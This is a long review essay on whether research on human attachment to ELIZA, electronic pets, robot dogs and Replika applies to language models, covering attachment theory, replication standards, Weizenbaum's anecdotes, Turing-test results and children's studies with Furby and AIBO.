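# Which findings about human attachment to earlier chatbots and robots hold for language models

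## The early machines, the meaning of attachment, and when a finding holds

Psychologists, roboticists and communication researchers have studied people's emotional ties to interactive machines since the 1960s, at first with a text program called ELIZA, later with electronic toys and robot animals, and from 2017 with Replika, a phone app that offers a friend or partner to talk to. They described people who confided in a program, nursed a toy or mourned a robot dog. Most of this work predates the wide use of large language models, systems such as those behind ChatGPT that are trained on large amounts of text and generate their own replies. Researchers still cite the older findings to explain the long personal conversations that many people now have with language models. How well those findings apply to language models depends first on how much the machines differ.

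### What the machines could do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. The user typed on an electric typewriter linked to a shared mainframe, and the program scanned each sentence for keywords. If a sentence began with "I am", the program put the remaining words after "How long have you been", whatever they meant (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). When it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or brought back a phrase it had transformed earlier. These stored phrases were its only memory. IEEE Spectrum puts the program's length at about 200 lines of code.

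Weizenbaum made the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist who hears about a boat trip can answer "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes the question has a purpose. The program could therefore rely on users to make sense of its replies. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum never meant to build a chatbot and wanted a platform for studying how people interpret a machine that cannot interpret them.

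The toys of the 1990s did not converse. Bandai's Tamagotchi (1996) was an egg-shaped keyring with a small screen and three buttons. It tracked button presses, the passing of time and a few values such as hunger and age, and it beeped for food or attention. If the owner neglected it for too long, the creature on the screen died. Tiger Electronics' Furby (1998), a furry owl-like toy, had simple sensors for light, sound, touch and tilt. It spoke an invented language at first and then more and more English. This looked like learning, but all its words were preprogrammed, and it could not pick up new ones from its owner.

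Sony's robot dog AIBO (1999) had a camera, microphones and touch sensors. The first model responded with tones and movement, and owners could praise or scold it through a sensor on its head, which changed which actions it repeated. Later models recognised some spoken commands, and the 2018 version connects to Sony's servers, so the name covers several quite different machines. Paro is a robot baby seal that the Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata developed for therapy. It has sensors for touch, light, sound, temperature and posture. It cries like a seal pup, learns to respond to a name, and repeats movements that led to stroking.

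When Replika launched in 2017, it was mostly a scripted chatbot, meaning a program that answers using hand-written rules or stored replies. *Building an Emotional conversation with Deep Learning*, an early set of company slides, describes its parts. Hand-written scenarios steered the conversation, a retrieval model picked replies from stored sets, and a small generative model handled some of the small talk. The app also used image recognition to ask about photographs and drew on a profile of the user.

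A current language model differs from these earlier machines most in open conversation. It can answer on almost any subject, ask a relevant follow-up question and return to a remark from hours earlier. No regular user of a 2026 model would recognise Shrager's 2024 description of language models as about as lost as ELIZA once a user took the conversation in a new direction.

A language model retains nothing when a conversation ends. Any memory across sessions comes from the product, which saves notes or old conversations and feeds them in again next time. Not all products do this, so participants in one study may talk to a partner with a year of shared history, while those in another talk to one that starts each conversation with none. Tamagotchi, AIBO and Paro stored some effects of how their owners treated them, but nothing that the owners told them. Stroking could change Paro's habits over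 days, whereas a language model adapts its tone, vocabulary and subject to the user within a few sentences.

Constant availability is the least new of the four properties. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) compares AI companions with other things people become attached to, and lists objects and pets as available on demand too. A Tamagotchi went everywhere its owner went, but ELIZA needed a terminal and an account at MIT. The thing always within reach can now talk, and it runs on a company's servers, so the company can alter it overnight, which nobody could do to a Furby in its owner's home.

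If people bond with machines mainly because of what they bring to the exchange, as Weizenbaum's boat example suggests, then findings from crude machines should apply well to language models, and better machines may add little. If the quality of the reply matters, the old findings probably understate the attachment a language model can produce. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, leans towards the first view. In *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an early 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kuyda recalls testing a simple banking chatbot in small Russian towns, where a glass-factory worker cried and said that no one else talked to her that way. A founder's recollection is weak evidence, but it offers some support for the first view because the chatbot was so simple.

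### Replika on both sides of the divide

Replika is hard to classify because its engine kept changing. The dates below come from the company's slides and statements and from *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of user reviews that pieced together a timeline from the developers' disclosures. Details of the 2021 model come from a talk by a Replika engineer, Fedorenko, in *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API").

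| Period | What generated Replika's replies |
|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Scripts and stored replies, with a small generative model |
| From March 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, alongside scripts |
| June 2020 to about January 2021 | Early access to the larger GPT-3, through OpenAI's servers |
| 2021 | The company's own version of GPT-2, at first with 774 million parameters and then 1.5 billion |
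| Early 2023 | Generative models for about 90% of the product, by Kuyda's estimate, against 10% at the start |
| 2026 | Replika 2.0, with rebuilt memory, voice and video calls |

Replika still combines language models with some scripted dialogue. Its 2021 engine was small even for its time. Fedorenko's team limited both the input and the output to about 100 tokens, roughly 75 English words. They also trained the model on earlier GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted, so the app was already selecting for what people liked to hear.

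A study of Replika users should therefore state when its data were collected as well as when it was published. De Freitas, who treats AI companions as a product of advances in language models, cites an analysis of Replika users by Ta and colleagues as evidence that such companions bring emotional gains. That analysis appeared in a March 2020 journal issue, so its participants had used the mostly scripted version. It is evidence about a different machine, though this doesn't make the citation wrong, and the analysis may even show that scripts were enough to bring those gains. Studies that span an update have a further problem, because users noticed when the engine changed. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) reports complaints that Replika's conversational style shifted after each update.

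### What counts as attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers. Bowlby thought attachment worked somewhat like a thermostat. The child monitors whether a protective figure is within reach, and seeks that figure out when a threat or separation lowers the child's sense of security below a set level. Later researchers extended the theory to adults.

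Attachment in this sense is a bond that serves four functions:

- The person seeks closeness to the figure.
- The person turns to the figure in distress, which psychologists call using it as a safe haven.
- The person uses the figure as a secure base, exploring and taking on hard things because the figure is there to come back to.
- Separation from the figure causes distress.

This definition depends mainly on the safe haven and the secure base. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, follow Ainsworth in holding that a bond is not an attachment if the person never sought security from it, even if it lasts, matters a great deal and causes grief when it ends. They add that the tie must be to one particular figure, which a matched substitute could not replace. Researchers disagree about whether users of today's companion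 chatbots meet this standard. De Freitas argues that they show all four functions, while Khan and Blagrove accept an earlier verdict that no current human-robot relationship qualifies.

A woman might chat with a companion chatbot every evening, enjoy it, and not miss it when the service closes. Her daily visits could be closeness-seeking, but they could as easily be habit. Because she feels no distress at separation, she is not attached to the chatbot, however many hours she has spent with it. Her case would look more like attachment if she had taken bad news to the chatbot before telling anyone else, felt bolder about a new job because she could talk it over at night, and grieved when the service closed.

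The same woman might well have attributed moods and intentions to the chatbot, which is called anthropomorphism. Even simple machines can prompt it. Khan and Blagrove point to owners of robot vacuum cleaners, who give the machines names and genders and rearrange the house for them. The woman might also have felt, while typing, that somebody was there. Researchers call this social presence, and it can disappear when she closes the app.

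People form one-sided, or parasocial, ties to television presenters and celebrities who do not know they exist. A chatbot, by contrast, replies to the person. "Parasocial" describes only the direction of communication. A parasocial tie may or may not serve any of the four functions of attachment, though some fans do grieve.

Dependence means needing something in order to manage. Most people depend on a phone for maps and messages but don't turn to the phone itself for comfort, so Khan and Blagrove do not count continued use of such a device as seeking closeness. Addiction adds a loss of control, and the person keeps using the thing despite harm and despite wanting to stop. Someone can have a secure and useful attachment without addiction, or be addicted to an app that gives no comfort.

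Measures need to separate liking from attachment because the two can move in opposite directions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly a language model sought a relationship with its users, and asked the users each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Over a month, sadness rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking model, while the quality of the relationship declined. A satisfaction survey alone would have missed the rise in sadness. But sadness at the end of a chat is a weak proxy for separation distress, and the researchers also counted reliance and self-disclosure as signs of attachment, which is looser than the four functions allow. Loose measures are common in this field. Khan and Blagrove found two questionnaires, both named the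 AI Attachment Scale, that share no underlying factor structure.

### What it takes to repeat a finding

A direct replication repeats a study with the same procedure and the same kind of machine, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure or machine. Any comparison between a Furby study and a language model study is conceptual at best, so a failure to replicate is hard to interpret, because more than the machine has changed. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) make this argument in *Building a Stronger CASA* about the CASA effect ("computers are social actors"), the claim that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers without intending to. They write that people have also changed since the first experiments, as household computer ownership in the United States rose from under 40% in 1997 to over 80% in 2016. If an old effect fails to appear with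 a language model, the cause may be the model or people's three decades of familiarity with computers. Running the old machine again with today's participants would help to separate the two.

Researchers can sometimes revive an early chatbot. Shrager describes how researchers recovered the script for a version of ELIZA and transcripts from 1960s experiments with it, and showed that the script reproduced the original conversations exactly. Language models that run on a company's servers may be harder to revive, since nobody outside can run one after the company retires it. According to a reporting checklist in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), researchers should therefore give the exact model version and the date of access, and avoid labels like "GPT-4". The paper itself lists its conversational partner as "gpt-4o", with no dated version.

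A sound result can become misleading later for two reasons. One is the novelty effect, a strong response to a technology that is new to the person, which fades with use. Khan and Blagrove estimate that the novelty period for robots lasts at least a few weeks. Of thirty studies of human-robot attachment that Mitchell and Jeon reviewed, sixteen lasted less than a day and only five ran for two months or more. Researchers therefore cannot tell from most of these studies whether people had formed a bond or were responding to novelty.

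The other is the capability artifact, a result that depends on what a particular machine could or could not do, and that better machines are therefore liable to change. Suppose users in 2021 had tired of Replika because it kept losing track of the conversation. That would be unsurprising with a limit of about 100 tokens, and it would be little help in predicting how people respond to a model that can process a whole book at once. Artifacts can also inflate an effect. Children fed their Tamagotchis partly because the creature died if they didn't, and a general-purpose assistant needs no such care.

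### Five verdicts

Khan and Blagrove score each of their criteria as met, not met or not tested, so that a study that fails a test is not counted the same as one that never ran it. This report applies the same reasoning to old findings, with one addition to account for some famous claims that lacked good evidence to begin with. Each finding in the following chapters receives one of five verdicts.

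- **Holds.** The original evidence was sound, and at least one study of a language model, with a comparable outcome and a suitable comparison group, found the same effect in the same direction. For a claim about lasting bonds, the study must also outlast the novelty period.
- **Holds in a changed form.** The core effect appears with language models, but studies show a clear difference in its size, its cause or the people who display it. A guess that it must be stronger now is not enough.
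- **Does not hold.** A study large enough to detect the effect looked for it with a language model and found nothing of note, or found the reverse. A null result from a small sample doesn't qualify.
- **Never established.** The original evidence could not support the claim even for the original machine, because it was an anecdote, lacked a control group or failed direct replication. If a good study of a language model later finds the effect, that result stands on its own and does not rescue the older one.
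- **Untested.** The original evidence was reasonable, but no one has run a close enough study with a language model. Replika studies from before 2020 cannot fill this gap, and those from 2020 and 2021 fill it only in part, given how small the model was and how much of the app still ran on scripts.

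## Anecdotes about ELIZA and what can be confirmed

Accounts of emotional ties to machines usually start with ELIZA and the ELIZA effect. Berry and Ciston (2024), members of a team that studies the program's archive, quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's narrow definition of the effect, which is that people read far more understanding into a computer's strings of words than the words warrant. Popular retellings go further and claim that users in the 1960s thought ELIZA was human, confided in it, kept using it after learning how it worked, and grew attached to it.

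Each of these can be true without the others. People may tell a secret to a program they know is not a person, for example, and those who briefly mistake it for one may never think of it again. The evidence for each also differs, and most of it comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA.

### How ELIZA turned a sentence into a reply

ELIZA's rules sat in a file separate from the program, which Weizenbaum called a script. His therapist script, DOCTOR, listed keywords. Under each keyword it held templates for cutting up a sentence, called decomposition rules, and patterns for building a reply out of the pieces, called reassembly rules. Weizenbaum traced the sentence "You are very helpful" through them in 1966:

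1. ELIZA reads the sentence from left to right and finds the keyword "you". As it reads, it swaps first and second person, so the text becomes "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the decomposition rules for "you" in order. The first needs the words "I remind you of" and fails. The second needs "I are", with anything before or after, and fits. ELIZA now has four pieces: an empty one, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
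3. The reassembly rule puts "What makes you think I am" in front of the fourth piece, and ELIZA types "What makes you think I am very helpful".
4. ELIZA records which reassembly rule it used and takes the next one when the same template fits again, so it works through the whole set before repeating itself.

Although the templates ignored meaning, Weizenbaum built in a little knowledge of people by ranking the keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I" because people who complain about everybody usually have a particular person in mind, so ELIZA asks who the user is thinking of.

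ELIZA's stored phrases came from sentences containing "my". The 1966 paper was vague about when the program reused them, but the source code has since been found in Weizenbaum's papers at MIT. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, explains that a counter cycled from one to four. ELIZA used its oldest stored phrase only if it found no keyword while the counter was at four.

Weizenbaum published a sample ELIZA dialogue that writers have reproduced ever since. In it, a young woman complains about her boyfriend and then her father, and ELIZA's last reply returns to the boyfriend. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out that every reply except the last responds only to the sentence just before it, so readers who found the conversation smooth had supplied the continuity themselves.

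### What Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, 1967 and 1976

The 1966 paper has only one sentence on people who took ELIZA for a human, in which Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that it was not one. He didn't say how many there were, who they were or what they had been told beforehand. He evidently thought the experiment still had to be done, because he then asked what design would make the test rigorous and sketched some possibilities, such as making ELIZA's replies gradually worse until people stopped believing they were talking to a human.

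The anecdote about the secretary appears in Weizenbaum's 1967 paper. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. He wrote that she knew she was talking to a machine. After he had watched her type a few sentences, she turned and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. He then criticised the program for hiding its misunderstandings and said its aim had to change.

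By 1976, when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum had become a prominent critic of handing such human work to computers. He describes the same behaviour by the secretary in the book but draws a much stronger conclusion. In the passages that Berry and Ciston reproduce, he wrote that people became emotionally involved with the program "very deeply" and that short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He offered no new observation of the secretary to support this.

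In a recording that the podcast 99% Invisible broadcast, Weizenbaum recalls asking the secretary into his office, sitting her down at the keyboard and looking over her shoulder to check that everything worked. In his 1967 account, trying the program was her idea. The difference matters a little, because if he suggested it, she may have been obliging her boss rather than showing interest in the program.

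She may have asked Weizenbaum to leave because she wanted to tell ELIZA something private, but she may just as well have disliked having her boss read whatever she typed, however trivial. Weizenbaum did not report what she wrote after he left, how long she stayed or whether she ever used the program again.

### What the archives have added

Later writers often merge the secretary with the young woman in the sample dialogue, though Weizenbaum never said they were the same person. Berry and Ciston looked for both women and found that the dialogue had changed between drafts. In a version dated 22 March 1965, the woman hopes to get along with her father, but in the printed version it is her mother. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum almost certainly constructed the printed dialogue, or at least heavily edited a real conversation. The dialogue illustrates the program's rules well, but it is poor evidence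 of how anyone felt.

The team considered whether the women might be composites or a running joke at MIT, but Berry and Ciston accept, based on the 1967 paper, that the secretary used the program. In August 2024 they added that they believed they knew her name "with a high degree of certainty" and were debating how to acknowledge her, but they did not publish the name there. Identifying her would confirm that she existed but would not explain why she asked for privacy.

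*Inventing ELIZA* (2026), by Ciston, Berry, Hay and colleagues, draws on archives at MIT, Stanford and UCLA. It presents the recovered source code along with scripts that had been missing for decades, and describes a more sophisticated system than earlier accounts did. It also considers whether the young woman in the dialogue was real or invented by Weizenbaum. The book mainly adds to what is known about the program, which ran many scripts besides the therapist.

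Experiments that the Harvard psychiatrist Gardner Quarton ran with Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch may provide better evidence about users. The group reported the experiments in two papers in 1967. They wanted to use a shared computer to study how two parties communicate, and according to Shrager they seem to have run Weizenbaum's own ELIZA with a slightly altered script called YapYap. In one published exchange, a subject reports feeling very depressed, usually when going to work, and the program prompts for more detail.

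Printouts from these sessions survived among the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who worked with the group in 1967 and 1968. Shrager knows of no other record of real people talking to the original ELIZA. Garfinkel thought such programs felt human to many users because the users applied their ordinary habits of making sense of what someone says, and he did not regard them as deluded. Researchers can test that view against the printouts, which preserve what people typed after an odd reply, but not whether anyone missed the program afterwards.

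### Taking the program for a human

In a Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have used ELIZA as a baseline in three such tests. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they ran a public online game. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked to a single partner for five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time and then had to pick the person.

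| Test | Judges who took ELIZA for the human | Judges who took a language model for the human | Judges who recognised a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22% | GPT-3.5: 20%; GPT-4 with its best prompt: 49.7% | 66% |
| 2024 | 22% | GPT-4: 54% | 67% |
| 2025 | 23% | GPT-4o: 21%; GPT-4.5 playing a character: 73% | 77% against ELIZA; 27% against GPT-4.5 playing a character |

The 2025 test had 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and produced 1,023 usable games. ELIZA won 31 of its 133 games (23%), while a program that judges could not tell from a person would win half. Most people can now tell that ELIZA is a machine within five minutes, at least when they know that one of their two partners is.

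Many of the judges who mistook ELIZA for a human did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to behave. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Weizenbaum's subjects in 1966 couldn't have reasoned this way, because they had no polite, articulate assistants to compare ELIZA with. The modern figure of 23% is therefore not an estimate of how many people it convinced at the time.

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate depended on its instructions, which told it to play a subdued, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who used slang, wrote mostly in fragments of under five words and never ended a sentence with a full stop. When Jones and Bergen told it only to convince the judge that it was human, it won 36% of its games, which was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. Judges mostly relied on style and manner, and few tested knowledge or reasoning.

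Weizenbaum's remark that some subjects were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human does not establish how readily people took it for one. Any count from the period would have to come from the Quarton group's sessions. There is separate evidence for language models. In short text conversations with a suitably instructed model and a real person, people judge the model to be the human more often than they correctly identify the person. This result has little bearing on companion apps because most of them advertise that they are artificial, as *Beyond humanism*, a paper on relations between people and chatbots, points out.

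### Confiding in it

The evidence that people confided in ELIZA comes largely from the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, but retellings make her behaviour sound common. 99% Invisible says Weizenbaum saw the same thing "over and over again", and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* presents one request as the behaviour of "people" in its title.

Weizenbaum's instructions to his subjects also make the transcripts hard to interpret. He explained in 1967 that, before a first conversation with DOCTOR, subjects were told to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to leave that role. If they did leave it, the replies quickly got worse. A transcript might look like a person confiding in a machine, but the troubles may have been invented, and the subject was in any case following instructions.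 Some subjects may have said true and painful things while playing the role, but we can't identify them from a transcript alone.

Other recollections from the period suggest amusement rather than attachment. Jeff Barnett, who worked with a copy of ELIZA at the research company SDC, remembered using it to amuse colleagues' partners during night shifts. In the same note, which Shrager reproduces, Barnett describes two psychology professors who laughed at the program and called it perfect for showing students how not to do therapy. These stories are no better as evidence than the secretary's, only less famous. A historian who chose them instead would have described a very different ELIZA effect.

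No one ever established that people confided in ELIZA. Later experiments on self-disclosure are much stronger evidence for judging language models. These experiments assign people to a human or a machine partner and count what they reveal.

### Carrying on after an explanation

Weizenbaum initially believed that a plain explanation of a program's inner workings would remove its mystique. At the start of his 1966 paper, he wrote that after such an explanation "its magic crumbles away", and the observer moves the program to a shelf of curiosities. He published ELIZA's rules partly to bring this about.

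The secretary's case seems to contradict Weizenbaum only if knowing that something is a machine counts as knowing how it works. She had watched him work for months, and in 1976 he took this as proof that she "surely" knew it was merely a program. He never mentioned explaining the templates to her. He also didn't compare people who had heard an explanation with people who hadn't, so he never established that users carried on even after an explanation.

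*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that makes part of that comparison for language models. The participants were 470 American adults with no specialist knowledge of AI. Three groups each watched one of three videos, all under five minutes long, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group watched no video. Everyone then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

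People who saw the companion video rated these capacities higher than the other groups did. The machine video, which explained how a model generates text, did not lower the ratings below those of people who saw no video. Nine months later the researchers repeated the study with 604 people and got the same pattern. This time they also had participants look up facts with a language model's help, and those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

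So the explanation did not change people's beliefs about the model's mind, but it did make them more careful with the model's output. It is therefore too simple to say that explanation does not help with language models. All three videos included the same short account of how a model learns from data, yet viewers of the companion video still attributed more of a mind to the model. If a company explains its technology accurately but sells it as a friend, customers may mostly take in the sales message.

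Chen and colleagues showed people a video and measured their opinions of language models in general. The study did not involve a relationship with a chatbot. No one has tested whether someone who has talked to a language-model companion every night for a year would talk to it less after an explanation. Evidence is mixed on whether knowing about the technology helps people even with the easier task of spotting a machine. In the 2023 Turing test, judges who knew more about language models did better, but in 2025 Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage from either knowledge or frequent chatbot use.

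### Becoming attached

Attachment has the weakest support. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that people quickly became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. The strong emotional ties he mentioned in the same passage, as Berry and Ciston quote it, were those that programmers form with their computers after short exposures. A few minutes of absorption is not attachment, and none of his accounts describes a user who turned to ELIZA in distress or missed it afterwards.

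ELIZA gave its users little reason to come back. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, a recent paper on why people credit others with understanding them, notes that the program never built up any picture of the user. Users could still have become attached to it, since people grow attached to things that know nothing about them, but ELIZA is a poor precedent for products that store a year of someone's confidences.

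The claim that people became attached to ELIZA was never established. Authors who cite it as the first case of attachment to a chatbot also tend to adopt the explanation that came with it, that users must be confused about what they are talking to. *Beyond humanism* disputes this explanation, arguing that users of companion chatbots know they are dealing with a machine and form relationships with it anyway. If that is right, most users would learn nothing from being told more often that their companion is an AI.

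## Observation of children and owners with Furby, AIBO and talking toys

Most people who tried ELIZA used it briefly at a terminal, and almost nobody recorded how these users felt afterwards. Children took electronic pets home, so researchers could ask families what happened there. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, did the best-known research of this kind, starting with the Tamagotchi in 1997.

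### Turkle's Furby fieldwork

Turkle and an assistant, Jennifer Audley, visited after-school centres around Boston and watched children aged 5 to 10 play with Furbies. They also sent Furbies home and asked the children and their parents to keep diaries. Hafner described the project in *As Robot Pets and Dolls Multiply, Children React in New Ways*, a New York Times report from about 2000. Audley said the researchers repeatedly asked whether the toy was alive, whether it was like a real pet and whether it knew the child. The children often ended up saying it was alive, but only "in a Furby kind of way".

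*Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) treats this answer as the latest step in a longer change. In the 1930s, the psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that children call a thing alive if it moves by itself, a view that later research largely overturned. Turkle found that children with early computer toys asked whether the toy could think for itself, while children with Tamagotchis and Furbies went by how they felt about the toy and how they imagined it felt about them. Turkle's 2011 book *Alone Together* calls this category "alive enough", meaning alive enough for some purpose. At a museum, a ten-year-old girl told Turkle that she would prefer a clean robot to the live Galápagos turtle on show because the turtle's water looked dirty.

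The Furby answer may partly reflect how the children were questioned. If an adult keeps asking whether a toy is alive, a child may try a middle answer because neither yes nor no has stopped the questions. Turkle also doesn't report how many children answered this way.

Turkle argued that people become attached to a digital creature by playing parent to it, and called nurturance the "killer app" of bonding with computers. The Tamagotchi came with instructions to feed it and play with it to fill the hearts on its "Hunger" and "Happy" screens, and Furby seemed to need its owner to teach it English. Furby also said "Kiss me!" aloud, whereas a child has to imagine that a teddy bear wants a hug.

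Turkle's main evidence on Furby comes from 30 children who took one home. She reports that most bonded with the toy and believed they had taught it English. When the Furbies began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own "cured". Khan and Blagrove's test for attachment includes this kind of loyalty to one particular figure, so the observation is better evidence of attachment than anything that survives from ELIZA.

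Audley, who rushed to children's homes with the new Furbies, explained the refusals differently from Turkle, who saw them as loyalty to a sick pet. Audley told Hafner that the children "felt betrayed, taken in and fooled" because the breakdown had exposed the toy as a machine, and that they did not want to invest in such an object again. Under either explanation, the child would turn down the new Furby.

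The fieldwork also did not compare the Furby with a toy that did everything the same except ask for care. It therefore did not establish that asking for care creates the bond, though the claim sounds plausible.

Turkle's next project bears on whether explaining how a machine works stops people from treating it as a companion, which Weizenbaum never tested. In 2001, 60 children visited MIT to meet Kismet, a robot head with facial expressions, or Cog, a humanoid upper body. Cog's developer showed the children how it worked and let them control it. By Turkle's account, the children were treating it as a playmate again within minutes. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, describes the work as "not experimental, but exploratory and qualitative". The families had volunteered. Each child spent less than an hour with a robot, so novelty could explain much of the enthusiasm.

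### The upside-down Furby

If someone holds a Furby upside down, it says "Me scared" and eventually starts to cry. Freedom Baird, then a graduate student at MIT, noticed around 1999 that this made her uncomfortable enough to turn it upright. She proposed an "emotional Turing test" based on how long people could bear to keep it upside down.

The American radio programme Radiolab (2011) had a handful of children hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby upside down. They held the doll for about five minutes, until their arms got tired, the hamster for eight seconds on average, and the Furby for about a minute. The presenter concluded that the children treated the Furby more like the hamster than the doll.

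This was a demonstration, not an experiment. The children were in a room together and could hear each other's reactions. A presenter prompted them as they handled the doll, the hamster and the Furby, in that order. Radiolab's web page for the item, *Furbidden Knowledge* (2011), mentions five children but names six, so it is unclear how many took part. The three objects also differed in too many ways at once. The hamster squirmed and could have been hurt, the doll was silent and the Furby made a noise.

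That noise may matter more than retellings suggest. When a girl named Luisa turned the Furby over, her first words were "Can you be quiet?", and once it was upright she said, "That's better." She said she hadn't wanted it to be scared only after the presenter asked why she had been so quick. She may have felt both irritation and pity. A Furby that made an equally annoying sound without mentioning fear would have helped to separate the two.

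The recording captures children who felt guilty about a toy while knowing it was a toy, but it does not show that they treat a Furby more like an animal than a doll. Experimenters have since studied a similar reluctance by asking people to switch robots off.

### AIBO beside a stuffed dog and a live one

The psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleague Batya Friedman led studies of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that did include comparisons. For *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (2004), they and their colleagues gave 80 children, from nearly three to just over six years old, a 45-minute session with an AIBO and a stuffed dog of about the same size, varying which dog came first. As the children played, interviewers asked some of them whether each dog could feel happy, for example, and others whether it could be a friend or whether hitting it was OK.

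The children's answers about the two dogs hardly differed, but their behaviour did. The researchers coded it from video:

| What the children did | Times with AIBO | Times with the stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Showed affection, such as petting or hugging | 294 | 310 |
| Explored or inspected it | 221 | 150 |
| Flinched or acted warily | 143 | 1 |
| Tried to get it to respond | 683 | 180 |
| Treated it roughly | 39 | 184 |
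| Made it move or speak, as with a puppet | 20 | 207 |

*Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009) compared AIBO with a live Australian Shepherd instead of a stuffed dog, in a study of 72 children aged 7 to 15. The children saw the live dog as more real and more alive. But they were no more willing to say that hitting the robot was OK than hitting the live dog, according to Jarrett's summary of the study, *What do children make of robot dogs?* (2009). Older children tended to see AIBO as less real than younger children did.

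Friedman, Kahn and Hagman turned to owners for *Hardware companions?* (2003), and coded 6,438 posts from online AIBO forums. Three-quarters of the group described AIBO as a piece of technology. Many of them also wrote about it as a companion with a mind, but few gave it moral standing, for instance by writing that it had rights or deserved respect. The children's answers do not follow that pattern:

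| What people attributed | Preschoolers, to AIBO | Preschoolers, to the stuffed dog | Forum members, to AIBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being alive or lifelike | 25% | 20% | 49% |
| Mental states | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| A social relationship | 76% | 82% | 59% |
| Moral standing | 63% | 67% | 12% |

Among Melson's older children, 76% gave AIBO moral standing, compared with 86% for the live dog. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) noted that this conflicted with the forum results and suspected that the questions were the cause. One question asked whether it was OK to throw AIBO in the garbage. A child might say no because it would be wasteful, as with an expensive computer.

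How the researchers collected the data probably matters too. The children had to answer a direct question about right and wrong, whereas the forum members wrote about whatever they liked, so an owner who never mentioned AIBO's rights had not denied them. The 12% is therefore closer to a measure of how often the subject came up than of how many owners would have said yes if asked.

In the 2012 study, Kahn's team asked more specific moral questions. Ninety children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. An experimenter then put the robot in a closet while it protested that this was unfair and that it was scared. Most of the children said that Robovie had feelings, could be a friend and could be trusted with secrets. They thought it deserved fair treatment, but also that people could buy and sell it and that it wasn't entitled to vote or be paid. So children may grant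 a machine some kinds of moral standing and refuse it others, and a single percentage can't show that difference.

An operator in the background controlled Robovie because the researchers wanted the robot to do more than it could alone. In that respect, Robovie may be a better guide than AIBO to today's talking machines.

### Pretending, believing and posting

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, told Hafner that children in pretend play behave as if practically everything is alive, but that this doesn't mean they are confused about what is alive. Turkle's observations can't rule out pretend play, because a child who believes a Furby is hungry and a child who is pretending to feed it do the same things.

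Kahn and colleagues thought the preschool study could show whether children were only pretending with AIBO. If the children had only been pretending with both AIBO and the stuffed dog, they should have behaved the same way with each. Flinching, in particular, suggested to the researchers that children saw AIBO as a possible threat, much as they might a live dog.

These differences show that the children told the two dogs apart, but not that they took AIBO for something like an animal. Children may flinch at AIBO, but people also flinch at a jack-in-the-box. A child who tells AIBO to kick a ball has noticed that it sometimes does, and children don't need to hop AIBO across the floor because it walks by itself. A remote-controlled car might have produced some of the same differences. The team did compare AIBO with a simple mechanical dog, but only among autistic children.

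The forum figures may also be unrepresentative, because they describe enthusiasts in the early 2000s. AIBO cost $1,500 or more, only some buyers wrote about it online, and owners who put theirs in a cupboard after a month had little reason to post. Even the enthusiasts were not all sure of their feelings. One wrote that he cared about his AIBO "as a pal" but didn't know how strong the attachment was. Some Japanese owners later held funerals for their robots, so people can be attached to a robot without talking about its rights.

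There is reasonable evidence that adult enthusiasts, in what they chose to write, often attributed minds to robots but seldom moral standing. This pattern was **never established** for people in general, because the findings on children contradict it. It remains **untested** for language models, since nobody seems to have coded users' posts about them using the same categories.

### Toys that run on language models

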